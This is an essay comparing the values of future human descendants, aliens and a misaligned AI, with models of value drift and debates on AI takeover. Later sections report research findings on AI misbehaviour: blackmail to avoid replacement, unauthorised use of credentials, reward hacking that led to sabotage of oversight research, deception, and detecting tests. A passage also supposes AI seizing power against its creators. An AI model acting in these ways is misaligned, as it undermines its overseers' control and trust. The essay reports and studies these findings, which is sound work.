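Our descendants will probably share our values to a large extent for the next few centuries, but they may not by the time they meet aliens. In the grabby aliens model, they would not meet another expansionist civilization for at least 200 million years, which is about 40,000 times as long as writing has existed. This matters because people who prefer a human future to an alien one usually assume that our descendants will share our values.

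Another society's values could resemble ours through inheritance or convergence. Inheritance, through genes, teaching and institutions, links us only to our descendants and may fade. Convergence occurs when similar problems produce similar values, even in unrelated lineages, so it could make aliens' values resemble ours as well as those of our descendants.

### A model of fading inheritance

Measure similarity to present human values on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Let *c* be the similarity that convergence alone would produce, which is where the average alien civilization stands. Today inheritance supplies the remaining 1 − *c*. Suppose that in each century a lineage keeps a fixed share of this inherited part and replaces the rest with whatever technological societies typically want. The inherited part then decays exponentially. If it halves every *h* years, our descendants'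 similarity to us after *t* years is

$$S(t) = c + (1-c)\,2^{-t/h}$$

The second term is their advantage over aliens. It shrinks towards zero, and *c* is the floor.

The table uses *c* = 0.3 and two half-lives, 10,000 years and 200 years. With the longer one, people today would have kept about 85 percent of what was distinctive about the values of Aristotle's time. The shorter one is a fiftieth as long. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson argues that the rate of cultural change has roughly tracked the rates of technological and economic change, and he expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Nobody has measured *c* or *h*, so the numbers are only illustrative.

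| Years from now | Descendants, slow drift | Descendants, fast drift | Aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With fast drift, our descendants are nearly as far from us as aliens within a thousand years. Slow drift only delays this. For our descendants to keep even half of their advantage over aliens until the earliest likely meeting, that advantage would need a half-life of 200 million years, 20,000 times the half-life in the slow case. Drift would therefore practically have to stop, and our descendants' similarity to us would depend on how much they had changed by then. If drift stopped after 1,000 years, their similarity would stay at 0.95 in the slow case and 0.32 in the fast one.

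The model assumes that all inherited values decay at the same rate, which is probably wrong. Vertebrates have changed greatly over 500 million years but still have backbones, because so much else in their bodies depends on them. Some values may last for the same reason, because much else in a civilization depends on them. If a tenth of the inherited part never decayed, our descendants would level off at 0.37 instead of 0.30 and would keep a small advantage over aliens forever.

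### How far moral views have moved

The laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, punish theft and false accusation, as modern laws do, but they also prescribe death for anyone who shelters a runaway slave. Fourteen centuries later, Aristotle still argued that some people are slaves by nature, whereas today every country bans slavery. Views can also change within a lifetime. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 percent did in 2021. But roughly nine in ten Americans continued to call adultery morally wrong over the two decades after Gallup first asked about it in 2001.

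In 2019, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues looked for stable attitudes in ethnographic records from 60 societies. They recorded how people judged seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. People judged these behaviours good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was in the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where openly stealing from someone could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

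This stability supports our descendants' advantage less than it seems to. All seven behaviours are forms of cooperation, and the mechanisms that favour cooperation in humans could favour it on other planets. If so, these behaviours belong to *c*, and aliens have them too. The values that would set our descendants apart from aliens come from our particular history or biology, and some of these, such as views about who counts as an equal or who may marry whom, have changed a lot in a few thousand years.

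History may exaggerate how much values drift, because people notice the attitudes that changed and take the others for granted. But it may also understate how far our descendants' values could drift, because every society on record has consisted of humans with much the same brains, which has kept their values similar. Descendants who redesigned their minds would lose that constraint.

### What competition would favour

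Hanson thinks that even without AI, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours if culture is as plastic as anthropologists report and change speeds up as he expects. He warns that they might go through as much cultural change in a decade as we would in a thousand years at current rates.

In *On Evolved Values*, he also predicts how selection would change our descendants' values. Evolution has favoured humans who had many descendants, but it did so through a mix of desires for things like food, sex and status. He argues that in a varied and changing environment, a creature that consciously wanted descendants would do better, because it could work out how to have them in any new situation. With enough further evolution, our descendants would then directly value having more descendants. This would apply to artificial minds too, and under any form of government. If a democracy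 decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the government.

If Hanson is right, the floor in the model is too high. Selection would push alien lineages and our descendants towards the same goal, so they would grow more like each other and less like us. An alien society that fixed its values early, when its members still loved their friends and enjoyed some kind of music, might then be closer to us than our own descendants would be after a million years of competition.

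Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how human descendants could become very unlike us. In one scenario, people upload their minds to computers and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs. The most efficient arrangements don't include whole persons, and eventually the economy runs without anyone who is conscious. In another, minds that spend time on humour, art, play and love are outcompeted by minds that only work. Bostrom doubts that competition would preserve these activities. They may have helped our ancestors advertise their health and intelligence, but future minds may have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as opening themselves to inspection.

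Bostrom's scenarios require either a large handicap for those who spend on enjoyment or a world in which the efficient can dispossess everyone else. Suppose that 99.9 percent of a population spends some of its income on enjoyment and grows by 1 percent a year, while the rest, the workaholics, reinvest everything. If the workaholics grow by 2 percent a year, they become the majority after about 700 years. If they grow by 1.1 percent, it takes about 7,000 years, and even growth of 1 percent a year would exceed the galaxy's energy supply before then. Once growth stopped, the workaholics could gain only by taking or buying what others owned.

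In 2024 Hanson began to stress a different danger. He argued that humanity once had many small cultures, and famine and war eliminated those with harmful habits. Now, he says, the world has fewer and larger cultures, and selection between them is too weak to correct mistakes such as very low birth rates. He expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to eventually replace these larger cultures. One reader, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, objects that such groups may change as they grow, and could rediscover liberal values. There is also some evidence that the world's cultures are not merging as Hanson suggests. In 2024 Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

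The two arguments are compatible if weak selection lets values drift now and strong selection replaces them later. Both depend on continued change. Hanson thinks the only way to prevent such change is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. Bostrom likewise thought that controlling evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Hanson thinks such control would not be worth the risk, because a civilization that kept its old values in a changing universe might slowly decay, and it could prevent competition only until it met aliens.

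### How drift could stop

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that values could soon become far more durable. Constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, any more than a spinning roulette wheel shows that the ball will never settle. Rulers have always died, failed to control what the next generation believed, and left behind institutions that drifted from their purpose. Advanced technology could remove each of these limits. Uploaded rulers might never die, and they could choose the preferences of the beings who came after them. Once a civilization had discovered nearly everything it could, new inventions would stop upsetting the existing order.

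The essay's most detailed mechanism comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In it, a dominant government writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it, and gives the AI control of the police and army. The government stores copies of the AI in many places in case one is lost. As the working versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

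A government wouldn't need permanent control at the outset. If it could secure power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. On this schedule, 27 periods would cover more than a billion years. If each renewal had a 99 percent chance of success, including the first, all 27 would succeed about 76 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, all 27 would succeed only about 6 percent of the time.

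Hanson disputes much of this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book. He points out that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlast any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it changes and decays. These are good reasons to doubt that values would last by default, but they are less persuasive against a system that keeps an exact copy of its original goals and checks itself against them, which no city or firm has ever been able to do. Such a system would still work only if someone first gave an AI the intended goals and the AI applied them sensibly to situations its makers never imagined. The US Constitution has lasted more than two centuries, but for most of its first century it coexisted with slavery, which suggests that a fixed text leaves a lot of room for values to change.

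The timing of lock-in matters as much as its chance of working. Suppose lock-in is equally likely in every year until it happens, with an even chance of happening within *L* years. On average, our descendants then keep *h*/(*h* + *L*) of their inherited similarity. With fast drift (*h* = 200), they keep two thirds if *L* is 100 years but only 2 percent if *L* is 10,000. With slow drift, the figures are 99 percent and 50 percent. If a civilization's technology makes both rapid drift and lock-in possible, the similarity it keeps would depend on how soon lock-in happens relative to the drift.

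Hanson also notes that MacAskill uses "lock-in" for two different processes. In one, a single power fixes its own values. In the other, competition continues until the fittest values win and nothing can displace them. Only the first could preserve much of our inheritance, because the second would fix values only after selection had finished shaping them, and aliens might well end up with the same values.

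Even the first kind preserves the values of whoever is in power, and those may not be typical human values. Forethought warns that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A future that preserved such a person's wishes would count as human-descended, but most people might well prefer the average alien future.

Communities can also try to preserve values without ruling anyone. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* observes that people have usually done this by building monasteries, and lists things that modern people might want to keep, such as truth-seeking, respect for individual autonomy and norms against hitting children. Benedictine monks still follow a rule from the sixth century, which is impressive by human standards. But a monastery preserves its values mainly among its own members, and what a civilization does with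 its stars depends on who controls them.

### Change we would approve of

A departure from present values is not always a loss, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. If present values include mistakes, a descendant who had corrected them would be further from us but better by our own standards. Carlsmith uses Aristotle as an example. On one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why. He would then have been acting against his own deeper values if he had somehow prevented abolition, and the distance between his views and ours would be no loss to him.

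The test of a change in values is whether the earlier people would approve of it if they understood the reasons, not whether the later people are pleased with the result. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad that nobody steered history towards people with values different from their own. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad of this too, so the later people's satisfaction doesn't show that the earlier people would have approved.

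Hanson doubts that reasoning has driven much of the change. He thinks competition, chance and new technology have been the main causes of shifts in values, and he expects that to continue. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought them over. For a shorter period, 1988 to 2006, the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the growth in American support for same-sex marriage came from individuals changing their minds rather than from the young replacing the old. People who have changed their minds can at least compare both views, but social pressure changes minds as well, so the finding doesn't prove that reflection was responsible.

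The model can take into account whether we would approve of the differences. With fast drift, our descendants after 1,000 years are at a distance of 0.68 from us (1 − 0.32), and aliens are at 0.70. Suppose that on reflection we would approve of half of our descendants' differences from us, because they reached them by arguments that started from our values, but only a tenth of the aliens' differences. The distance that counts as a loss is then 0.34 for our descendants and 0.63 for aliens. If Hanson is right that competition and chance cause most of the changes, we might approve of only a tenth of our descendants' differences too. Their loss would then be 0.61, almost as large as the aliens'.

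So the causes of change matter more than its speed. Locking in values early is also much less attractive, since it would stop the changes we would welcome along with the rest. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one now would be a great mistake. He would rather reach a state he calls "viatopia", in which many moral views can flourish, the major options are still open, and society can guide itself towards a very good future without having chosen one in advance. Keeping options open allows time for values to improve through reflection, but also for them to drift, unless the society can tell the two apart.

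### If drift erased the difference

Some people conclude that if our distant descendants will be as strange to us as aliens, we have no reason to prefer them. This is partly correct. Someone who cares only about how closely the future matches her values, and is certain that unwelcome drift in values will never stop, should be nearly indifferent between the two in the long run, because shared ancestry will eventually stop making our descendants' values any closer to hers.

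Few people could be that certain. Suppose drift has a 10 percent chance of stopping early enough to preserve half of our descendants' inherited similarity, and otherwise none of it survives. With *c* at 0.3, their expected advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.035. That is small, but it applies to everything they would ever do. Lock-in could outweigh this advantage only if it were also likely to preserve values much worse than the average alien's.

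The conclusion also assumes that we can't influence drift. We can't influence the values of aliens, but we may be able to influence those of our descendants, so a person who expects terrible drift has a reason to try to prevent it. Carlsmith argues against Hanson that if the default future would be worthless by our standards even after reflection, anyone who cares about the future should want more control over it. He shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future people, but denies that it always amounts to brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who has a conscience, hasn't altered Sally's mind, because she never existed.

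Others may prefer our descendants for reasons other than similarity. Parents don't usually stop caring about a child who rejects their religion, and someone could care about humanity's descendants in the same way, as the continuation of a family or a shared project. Changes in values wouldn't remove that attachment, although it may weaken over millions of generations. It would be hard to feel much kinship with the descendants Hanson predicts, who would value their ancestors, if at all, only as a means of producing more descendants.

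## Whether a misaligned AI from Earth would be worse than aliens

A misaligned AI could replace human values within a few years, whereas drift would take centuries or longer to separate our descendants' values from ours. Some researchers think such a replacement would be worse than leaving space to aliens, because aliens would at least have evolved as we did. Others think the AI would be more like us than any alien, because it would have learned from human writing. The main estimates date from before 2025, and experiments since then support parts of both views.

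### Soares's odds

Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, sorted possible futures into seven categories and gave odds for each in several scenarios. In one scenario, a random alien species that has kept control of its own superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and uses everything within our reach for its own goals. In another, humans build a superintelligent AI that lacks the goals they would ideally want it to have.

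For the aliens, his odds across the first six categories are 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5. These add up to 92, so the third category gets 40/92, or 43 percent. For misaligned AI, he gives odds of 1 to 9 between two categories and almost no probability to the others.

| Outcome | Definition | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 1% | under 0.5% |
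| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with human civilizations much better than ours | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43% | under 0.5% |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of experience | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no experience | 27% | 90% |
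| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 5% | under 0.5% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

Soares calls these numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and they are not based on a model. He published them because they convey more than words like "unlikely".

Soares gives the 43 percent even though he doubts that most technological species are conscious. He guesses that the most common kind of alien has no experiences but still has a rich, strange culture that humans would be glad existed. He thinks the next most common kind also has no experiences, and turns everything it reaches into something trivial.

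By these odds, aliens have a 46 percent chance of producing a future that is Pretty Good or better, and misaligned AI has at most a 1.5 percent chance. How much better this makes the aliens depends on how much the categories differ in value. Suppose a Pretty Good future is worth 1, a Weak Utopia 10 and a Strong Utopia 1,000, and ignore the other categories. The aliens' expected value is then (1,000 + 10 + 40)/92, or about 11.4, and 95 percent of it comes from their 1 percent chance of a Strong Utopia. If misaligned AI had a 0.4 percent chance of a Strong Utopia, which is consistent with the table, that alone would add 4 to its expected value. So if a Strong Utopia is worth far more than the other outcomes, the size of the gap depends on tiny probabilities that Soares did not try to estimate.

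### Evolved minds and trained minds

Soares expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI because a similar process formed their values and ours. In humans, natural selection produced many separate desires, such as for food, company and the safety of one's children. He expects it to produce a different but overlapping set in each alien species. AI developers instead reward a system for doing well at tasks that they hope require intelligence. The resulting desires could be any that happened to accompany high scores.

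Developers could try to imitate evolution by putting many AIs together and rewarding the ones that multiply. Soares expects this to bring almost no improvement, because AIs are built very differently from animals and the designers would get many details of the environment wrong. He also thinks misaligned AIs are much less likely than aliens to be conscious.

He admits that his guess about evolved aliens could easily be wrong, and that aliens might have almost nothing in common with us. Evolution also gives only limited grounds for hope, since the loyalty it favours may extend only to relatives and partners.

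His account of training also leaves out an important step, in which a language model first learns to predict what humans have written. The account therefore fits a program that learns by playing games better than it fits a language model. If the prediction step passes on human values, an AI from Earth has a connection to us that no alien has.

### Learning from human writing

In an online exchange in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that turning the universe over to aliens would preserve 50 to 90 percent of the value it would have under human control. For AIs that take over, he estimated 10 to 30 percent. He reasoned that aliens are in roughly the same position as we are, so he should be fairly content to swap places with them. He thought this argument applied less to AIs.

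Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, called this "a pretty bizarre view" because AIs learn from our data and their makers will presumably try hard to give them acceptable goals, whereas nothing pushes aliens towards human values in particular. He compared Greenblatt's preference to choosing aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants. He also said that aliens would probably build AIs and redesign themselves, which would take them further from their evolved starting point.

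Barnett and Greenblatt disagree less about AI than about aliens. Barnett gave unaligned AI built immediately 15 percent of the value of aligned AI built immediately, which is within Greenblatt's range. But the figures are not quite comparable, because Barnett cares a lot about people alive today, while Greenblatt was thinking mainly about what would happen to the rest of the universe. Barnett gave even aligned AI only 50 percent if it arrived a century later, when most people alive today would be dead.

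In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) develops the argument from the standpoint of a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, regardless of whose it is. He expects an AI trained largely on human data to absorb human ideas about what is valuable and to form preferences similar but not identical to ours. Such an AI might even serve utilitarian goals better than humans do, because few humans are utilitarians, and when people bring large numbers of conscious beings into existence, they usually do so for food. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he sees little reason to consider such AIs less deserving of life and liberty than humans.

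Barnett grants that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. A con artist, for example, understands honesty without practicing it. The researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the gap with a toy model in which human moral concepts can be combined into a million different value systems, one of which is his own. Humanity holds some of these systems, including Shah's, since he is human. An AI civilization holds a random selection, so if it held a thousand systems, the chance that they included his would be 0.1 percent.

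This is a good reason to prefer humans to AIs, but it also supports Barnett's point about aliens. Aliens may not share our moral concepts at all, in which case their values would come from far more than a million possibilities and would be even less likely to match Shah's.

In reply to the essay, Greenblatt argued that most of the value in the future will come from beings who deliberately try to create it. If two civilizations both try to create good experiences but differ slightly about which ones are best, he thinks each could easily consider the other's results a hundred times less valuable for the same amount of computing. He expects thoughtful humans to come closer to his views after long reflection than AIs would. But a hundredfold loss from small differences should apply to aliens too, which is hard to reconcile with valuing alien control at least half as much as human control.

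### What a takeover would reveal

Greenblatt's low estimate for AI applies only to AIs that have seized control from humans. He considers such a takeover strong evidence that the AIs' makers failed to give them the intended goals.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the first very powerful AI has goals close to what its makers wanted. Suppose also that the chance it takes over is 5 percent if it has such goals and 70 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 24.5 percent, which is about what Greenblatt expected. But if a takeover happens, the chance that the AI has such goals falls from 70 percent to 0.035/0.245, or about 14 percent. So even if learning from human data makes most AIs fairly humane, that may be little evidence that the ones that take over would be humane.

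Barnett doubted that a takeover is strong evidence about an AI's goals. He found the term "takeover" vague, and asked whether it would cover European imperialism or the influence that clever people have now. Greenblatt said he meant an AI carrying out something like a coup, against its creators' intentions. Even with that definition, the strength of the evidence depends on how often an AI with good goals would seize power. If the chance were 30 percent instead of 5, perhaps because such an AI thought humans were about to cause a disaster, AIs with good goals would carry out half of all takeovers.

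Greenblatt also described a way training could go wrong, in which developers train a model on vast amounts of low-quality web text, then reward it heavily for results. If the model sometimes earned more reward by fooling the people who checked its work, training would favour systems that were good at fooling people and ruthless in pursuit of reward. He thought this scenario somewhat worse than the likely one. Barnett answered that evolution and culture also reward deception, since humans often mislead each other about their motives, and that we would expect the same of aliens.

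He is right that deception alone doesn't distinguish AIs from aliens. But they differ at least partly because the comparison includes only AIs that take over, which mostly leaves out those that turned out as their makers hoped. An average over alien civilizations still includes those whose members turned out kind.

### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* which AIs we should be content to be replaced by. The essay is the usual starting point for this debate, and *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* later analysed it with the help of language models. He calls an AI "unaligned" if it isn't trying to do what its makers want. This category is broader than misaligned AI, because the makers might, on reflection, approve of some unaligned AIs' goals.

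Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction left nothing of value, a good successor would have to be at least 90 percent as good as an aligned AI.

He warns against confusing the question of whether an AI's welfare matters with the question of whether its goals are good. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still do something worthless with the galaxy. Optimists often think of AIs as our children, but he considers it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximizing some equivalent of profit.

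Still, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, which is deliberately far-fetched, we simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilization, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from a civilization that had simulated it, which seems better for everyone than a 10 percent risk of extinction. To avoid rewarding selfish civilizations, we would first test whether the simulated civilization would make the same offer. Readers objected that predicting this could be as hard as aligning an AI.

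In Christiano's example, the simulated beings are trustworthy because they come from the same kind of process as we do, which supports Soares's ranking. The less an AI's origins resemble ours, the weaker the golden-rule case for handing over to it. Christiano's best guess was that the flourishing of an unaligned AI would recover 25 percent of the value lost by building it, though he thought further reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90 percent. Greenblatt's and Barnett's figures are close to his, but both had read his essay, so the agreement is weak evidence.

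He would consider handing over to a successor, even one that was probably good, only if alignment proved too difficult. An aligned AI would let humans keep thinking about what they want, and they could still hand over later.

### What trained models appear to value

Researchers can now measure some of the values that training produces, which none of these writers could do when they made their estimates. In 2025 Saffron Huang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined more than 300,000 conversations with its model Claude and catalogued over 3,000 values that its answers expressed. The most common were professional ones such as helpfulness and transparency. Values such as dominance and amorality were rare and seemed to appear mostly when users had got around the model's safeguards.

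Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then worked out the scale of values that best fit the answers. Larger models' choices were more consistent and more similar to one another. Some of the choices were also disturbing. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI surely didn't intend. But Ariba Khan and colleagues found in another 2025 study that the values models express in surveys change a lot with the format of the questions, so the exact ratio may mean little.

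These results are more consistent with Barnett's picture than with Soares's, because the models' values are recognisably human, including their prejudices. Those values may not survive further training, however.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training can change a model's character broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and in some of them wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered too. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported that some models gave malicious answers up to 50 percent of the time.

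Researchers at OpenAI examined the internal activity of a model trained in a similar way and found a pattern that largely controlled the effect. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's normal behaviour. The original training seems to have brought out a villainous character the model had already learned from human writing, rather than giving it goals unrelated to anything human.

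Another experiment comes closer to Greenblatt's scenario. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to deceive and to cooperate with imaginary criminals, and in 12 percent of tests it tried to sabotage research on detecting cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this. Rewarding results can therefore corrupt a model's wider character, though how the model interprets its own behaviour seems to matter as much as the reward.

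Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on how a new model behaved in testing. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the model played an office assistant that learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the test to leave it few other options, and found no sign of a coherent hidden goal. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model sometimes finished a task by using login credentials it had no permission to use. In OpenAI's 2025 figures for typical ChatGPT conversations, about 2 percent of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive, down from about 5 percent for an earlier model.

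This evidence shows that training on human text can produce humanlike values, and that later training can damage them. It is much weaker evidence about a far more capable system. Even if a model handles everyday requests much as a decent person would, no one has tested how it would decide what to do with a galaxy. A more capable system might also revise its goals as it reflected on them.

Tests are also less reliable when models can tell they are being tested. In one set of tests in 2025, about 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts contained remarks about being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Greenblatt's point about takeovers also applies. An AI that seized power would probably be one whose tests had failed to reveal its goals, so a survey of typical models might not include any like it.

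Even so, Soares's odds now look too confident. He gave misaligned AI less than a 0.5 percent chance of each of the three good outcomes, partly because he thought substantial overlap with human values was implausible. But the values of the models developers have built overlap a good deal with ours. This makes a misaligned AI more likely to preserve something we care about, but it also makes it harder to assume that the AI would be indifferent to us.

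### Whether indifference is safer

Someone mainly worried about very bad futures might prefer an AI that ignores everything humans care about. Aliens with feelings like ours could be cruel or fanatical, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no interest in hurting anyone. Soares accepts that aliens who share some of our concerns could make the future either better or worse than such an AI would, but guesses that the overlap does more good than harm.

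We can roughly compare the two by counting every future that is Pretty Good or better as +1, both kinds of Meh as 0, and a Weak Dystopia as −*x*. On his odds, the aliens' expected value is then (42 − 5*x*)/92, while the misaligned AI's is close to 0. Anyone who thinks a typical dystopia is more than about eight times as bad as a Pretty Good future is good (*x* above 8.4) should therefore prefer the AI.

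The result depends on misaligned AI almost never producing a dystopia. In a 2017 paper, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor gave a reason to doubt this. Pain seems to have evolved as a simple way to control behaviour, and an AI that built large numbers of artificial workers might also use pain to control them, with no wish to hurt them but no reason to stop.

An AI that shared a few human goals could be even worse. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined an AI devoted only to preserving the human species, and thought it would be much worse than extinction by nuclear war. Another replied that the most efficient way to preserve humans would be to keep them unconscious in containers. The experiments with insecure code also raise the possibility that an AI could understand human welfare and learn to act like a villain. Soares puts the chance that aliens would cause a dystopia at about 5 percent. If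 misaligned AI were as likely to cause one of the same severity, the argument for preferring misaligned AI to aliens would disappear, however bad the dystopia.

### Aliens who lost control of their own AI

Soares's table compares misaligned AI only with aliens who succeeded in controlling their own AI, and many aliens may have failed. His wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves this way. He thinks the problem is hard but not extremely hard, and that some species will be cleverer or better coordinated than humans when they face it. A hive species, for instance, might not need to rush. He would have guessed less than a third if humans, the only such species we know of, weren't handling the problem so badly.

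If two thirds of alien civilizations follow the odds in the table and one third follow the odds for misaligned AI, the chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better falls from 46 to about 30 percent. Unconscious Meh becomes the most likely outcome, at 48 percent. Misaligned AIs could make up more than a third of the civilizations that expand. If AIs that escaped control were twice as likely to expand as species that kept control, they would make up half.

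If some alien civilizations lose control to their own misaligned AI, aliens are still better on average than a misaligned AI from Earth, but by less, as long as their misaligned AI is no worse than ours. For example, if a third of alien civilizations are taken over by AI exactly as good as our misaligned AI, the average advantage of aliens shrinks by a third.

Barnett's argument implies that alien AIs would be worse than AIs from Earth, at least by human standards. An AI trained on alien records would pick up alien concepts and might then distort them, which would put it two steps away from us. At the middle of Greenblatt's ranges, aliens have 70 percent of the value of human control, and a misaligned AI from Earth has 20 percent. If a misaligned AI from another planet is worth nothing and a third of alien civilizations lose control of their AI, the average alien civilization is still worth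 about 47 percent. More than 71 percent of them would have to lose control before our own misaligned AI was better than the average alien civilization.

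## How the comparison changes the value of human survival

How far aliens could make up for human extinction depends on how much of our part of the universe they would eventually reach and how well they would use it. An AI takeover is different because the AI may use that region itself and keep aliens out.

### The two losses

Let *H*, *A* and *M* be the value that a human-descended civilization, an alien civilization and a misaligned AI from Earth would each create per unit of resources. Let *s* be the recovered share, the part of our resources that others would use if we did not. If humans die out and leave no successor, others eventually create *sA* with those resources. If a misaligned AI takes over and expands as far as humans would have, it creates *M*. Compared with a human-descended future, the losses are

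$$L_{\text{extinction}} = H - sA \qquad\qquad L_{\text{takeover}} = H - M$$

The table sets *H* to 1 and uses the midpoints of Greenblatt's ranges, 0.7 for *A* and 0.2 for *M*.

| Recovered share | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If no other civilization would ever arrive, extinction is a greater loss than takeover. The two losses are equal when *M* = *sA*, whatever *H* is. Here that happens at a recovered share of 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent, and above that share takeover is worse. Riché estimated the 84 percent while working on a different question from Greenblatt's, so the figures only illustrate how the comparison works.

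If *A* is negative, survival becomes more valuable than it would be in an otherwise empty universe. Suppose aliens would fill space with suffering, and *A* is −0.5. With a recovered share of 0.84, the loss from extinction is 1 + 0.42 = 1.42, because humans would also have kept the aliens out. Even a misaligned AI would be better than extinction as long as *M* was above −0.42. Tomasik's 50 percent threshold comes from the same formula, with *H* at −0.5 and *A* at −1.

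Some takeovers would not lead to expansion. An AI might be able to kill everyone but unable to keep its own power stations running afterwards. The loss would then be *H* − *sA*, as in any other extinction. Riché suggests training early AIs to prefer not to settle space, a preference that humans could remove later if they kept control. On the figures above, stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.59 − 0.20 = 0.39 if other civilizations would recover 84 percent of the resources, and loses 0.20 if they would recover none.

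Preventing extinction also secures only a chance of a good future. Suppose there is an even chance that a misaligned AI later takes over and expands, producing a future worth 0.2. Survival is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The future left to aliens after extinction is worth 0.59, so preventing extinction gains only about 0.01. But if a third of alien civilizations also lose control of their AI, with worthless results, *A* falls to 0.47 and the gain rises to about 0.21.

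### Tabarrok and Guthmann

Maxwell Tabarrok made an early version of the argument in 2022. He started with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the second war destroys the whole human future. Tabarrok argued that this would no longer hold if we discovered intelligent aliens nearby, because they could fill the galaxy instead. The deaths of the first 99 percent would then matter most. He added that Hanson's model supports a similar conclusion even if we never find aliens.

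He also thought that people who care about the distant future should then accept more risk to make that future better. Extinction would no longer be so much worse than other disasters, and preventing a collapse of civilization would matter almost as much as preventing extinction.

A reader objected that humanity could do far more in its own solar system before aliens arrived than it does on Earth today, and that losing this would still make the second war much worse than the first. The objection is sound unless the aliens are very close, because nobody can recover the energy wasted before they arrive.

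In a reply the same week, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that Tabarrok had set *A* equal to *H* in the formula, which assumes that aliens would turn resources into welfare as efficiently as humans. Guthmann accepted this for lack of evidence to the contrary, but suggested that models drawing on evolutionary biology and economic history might show whether human society is unusual. He doubted that anyone could build good models yet.

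### Riché's three hypotheses

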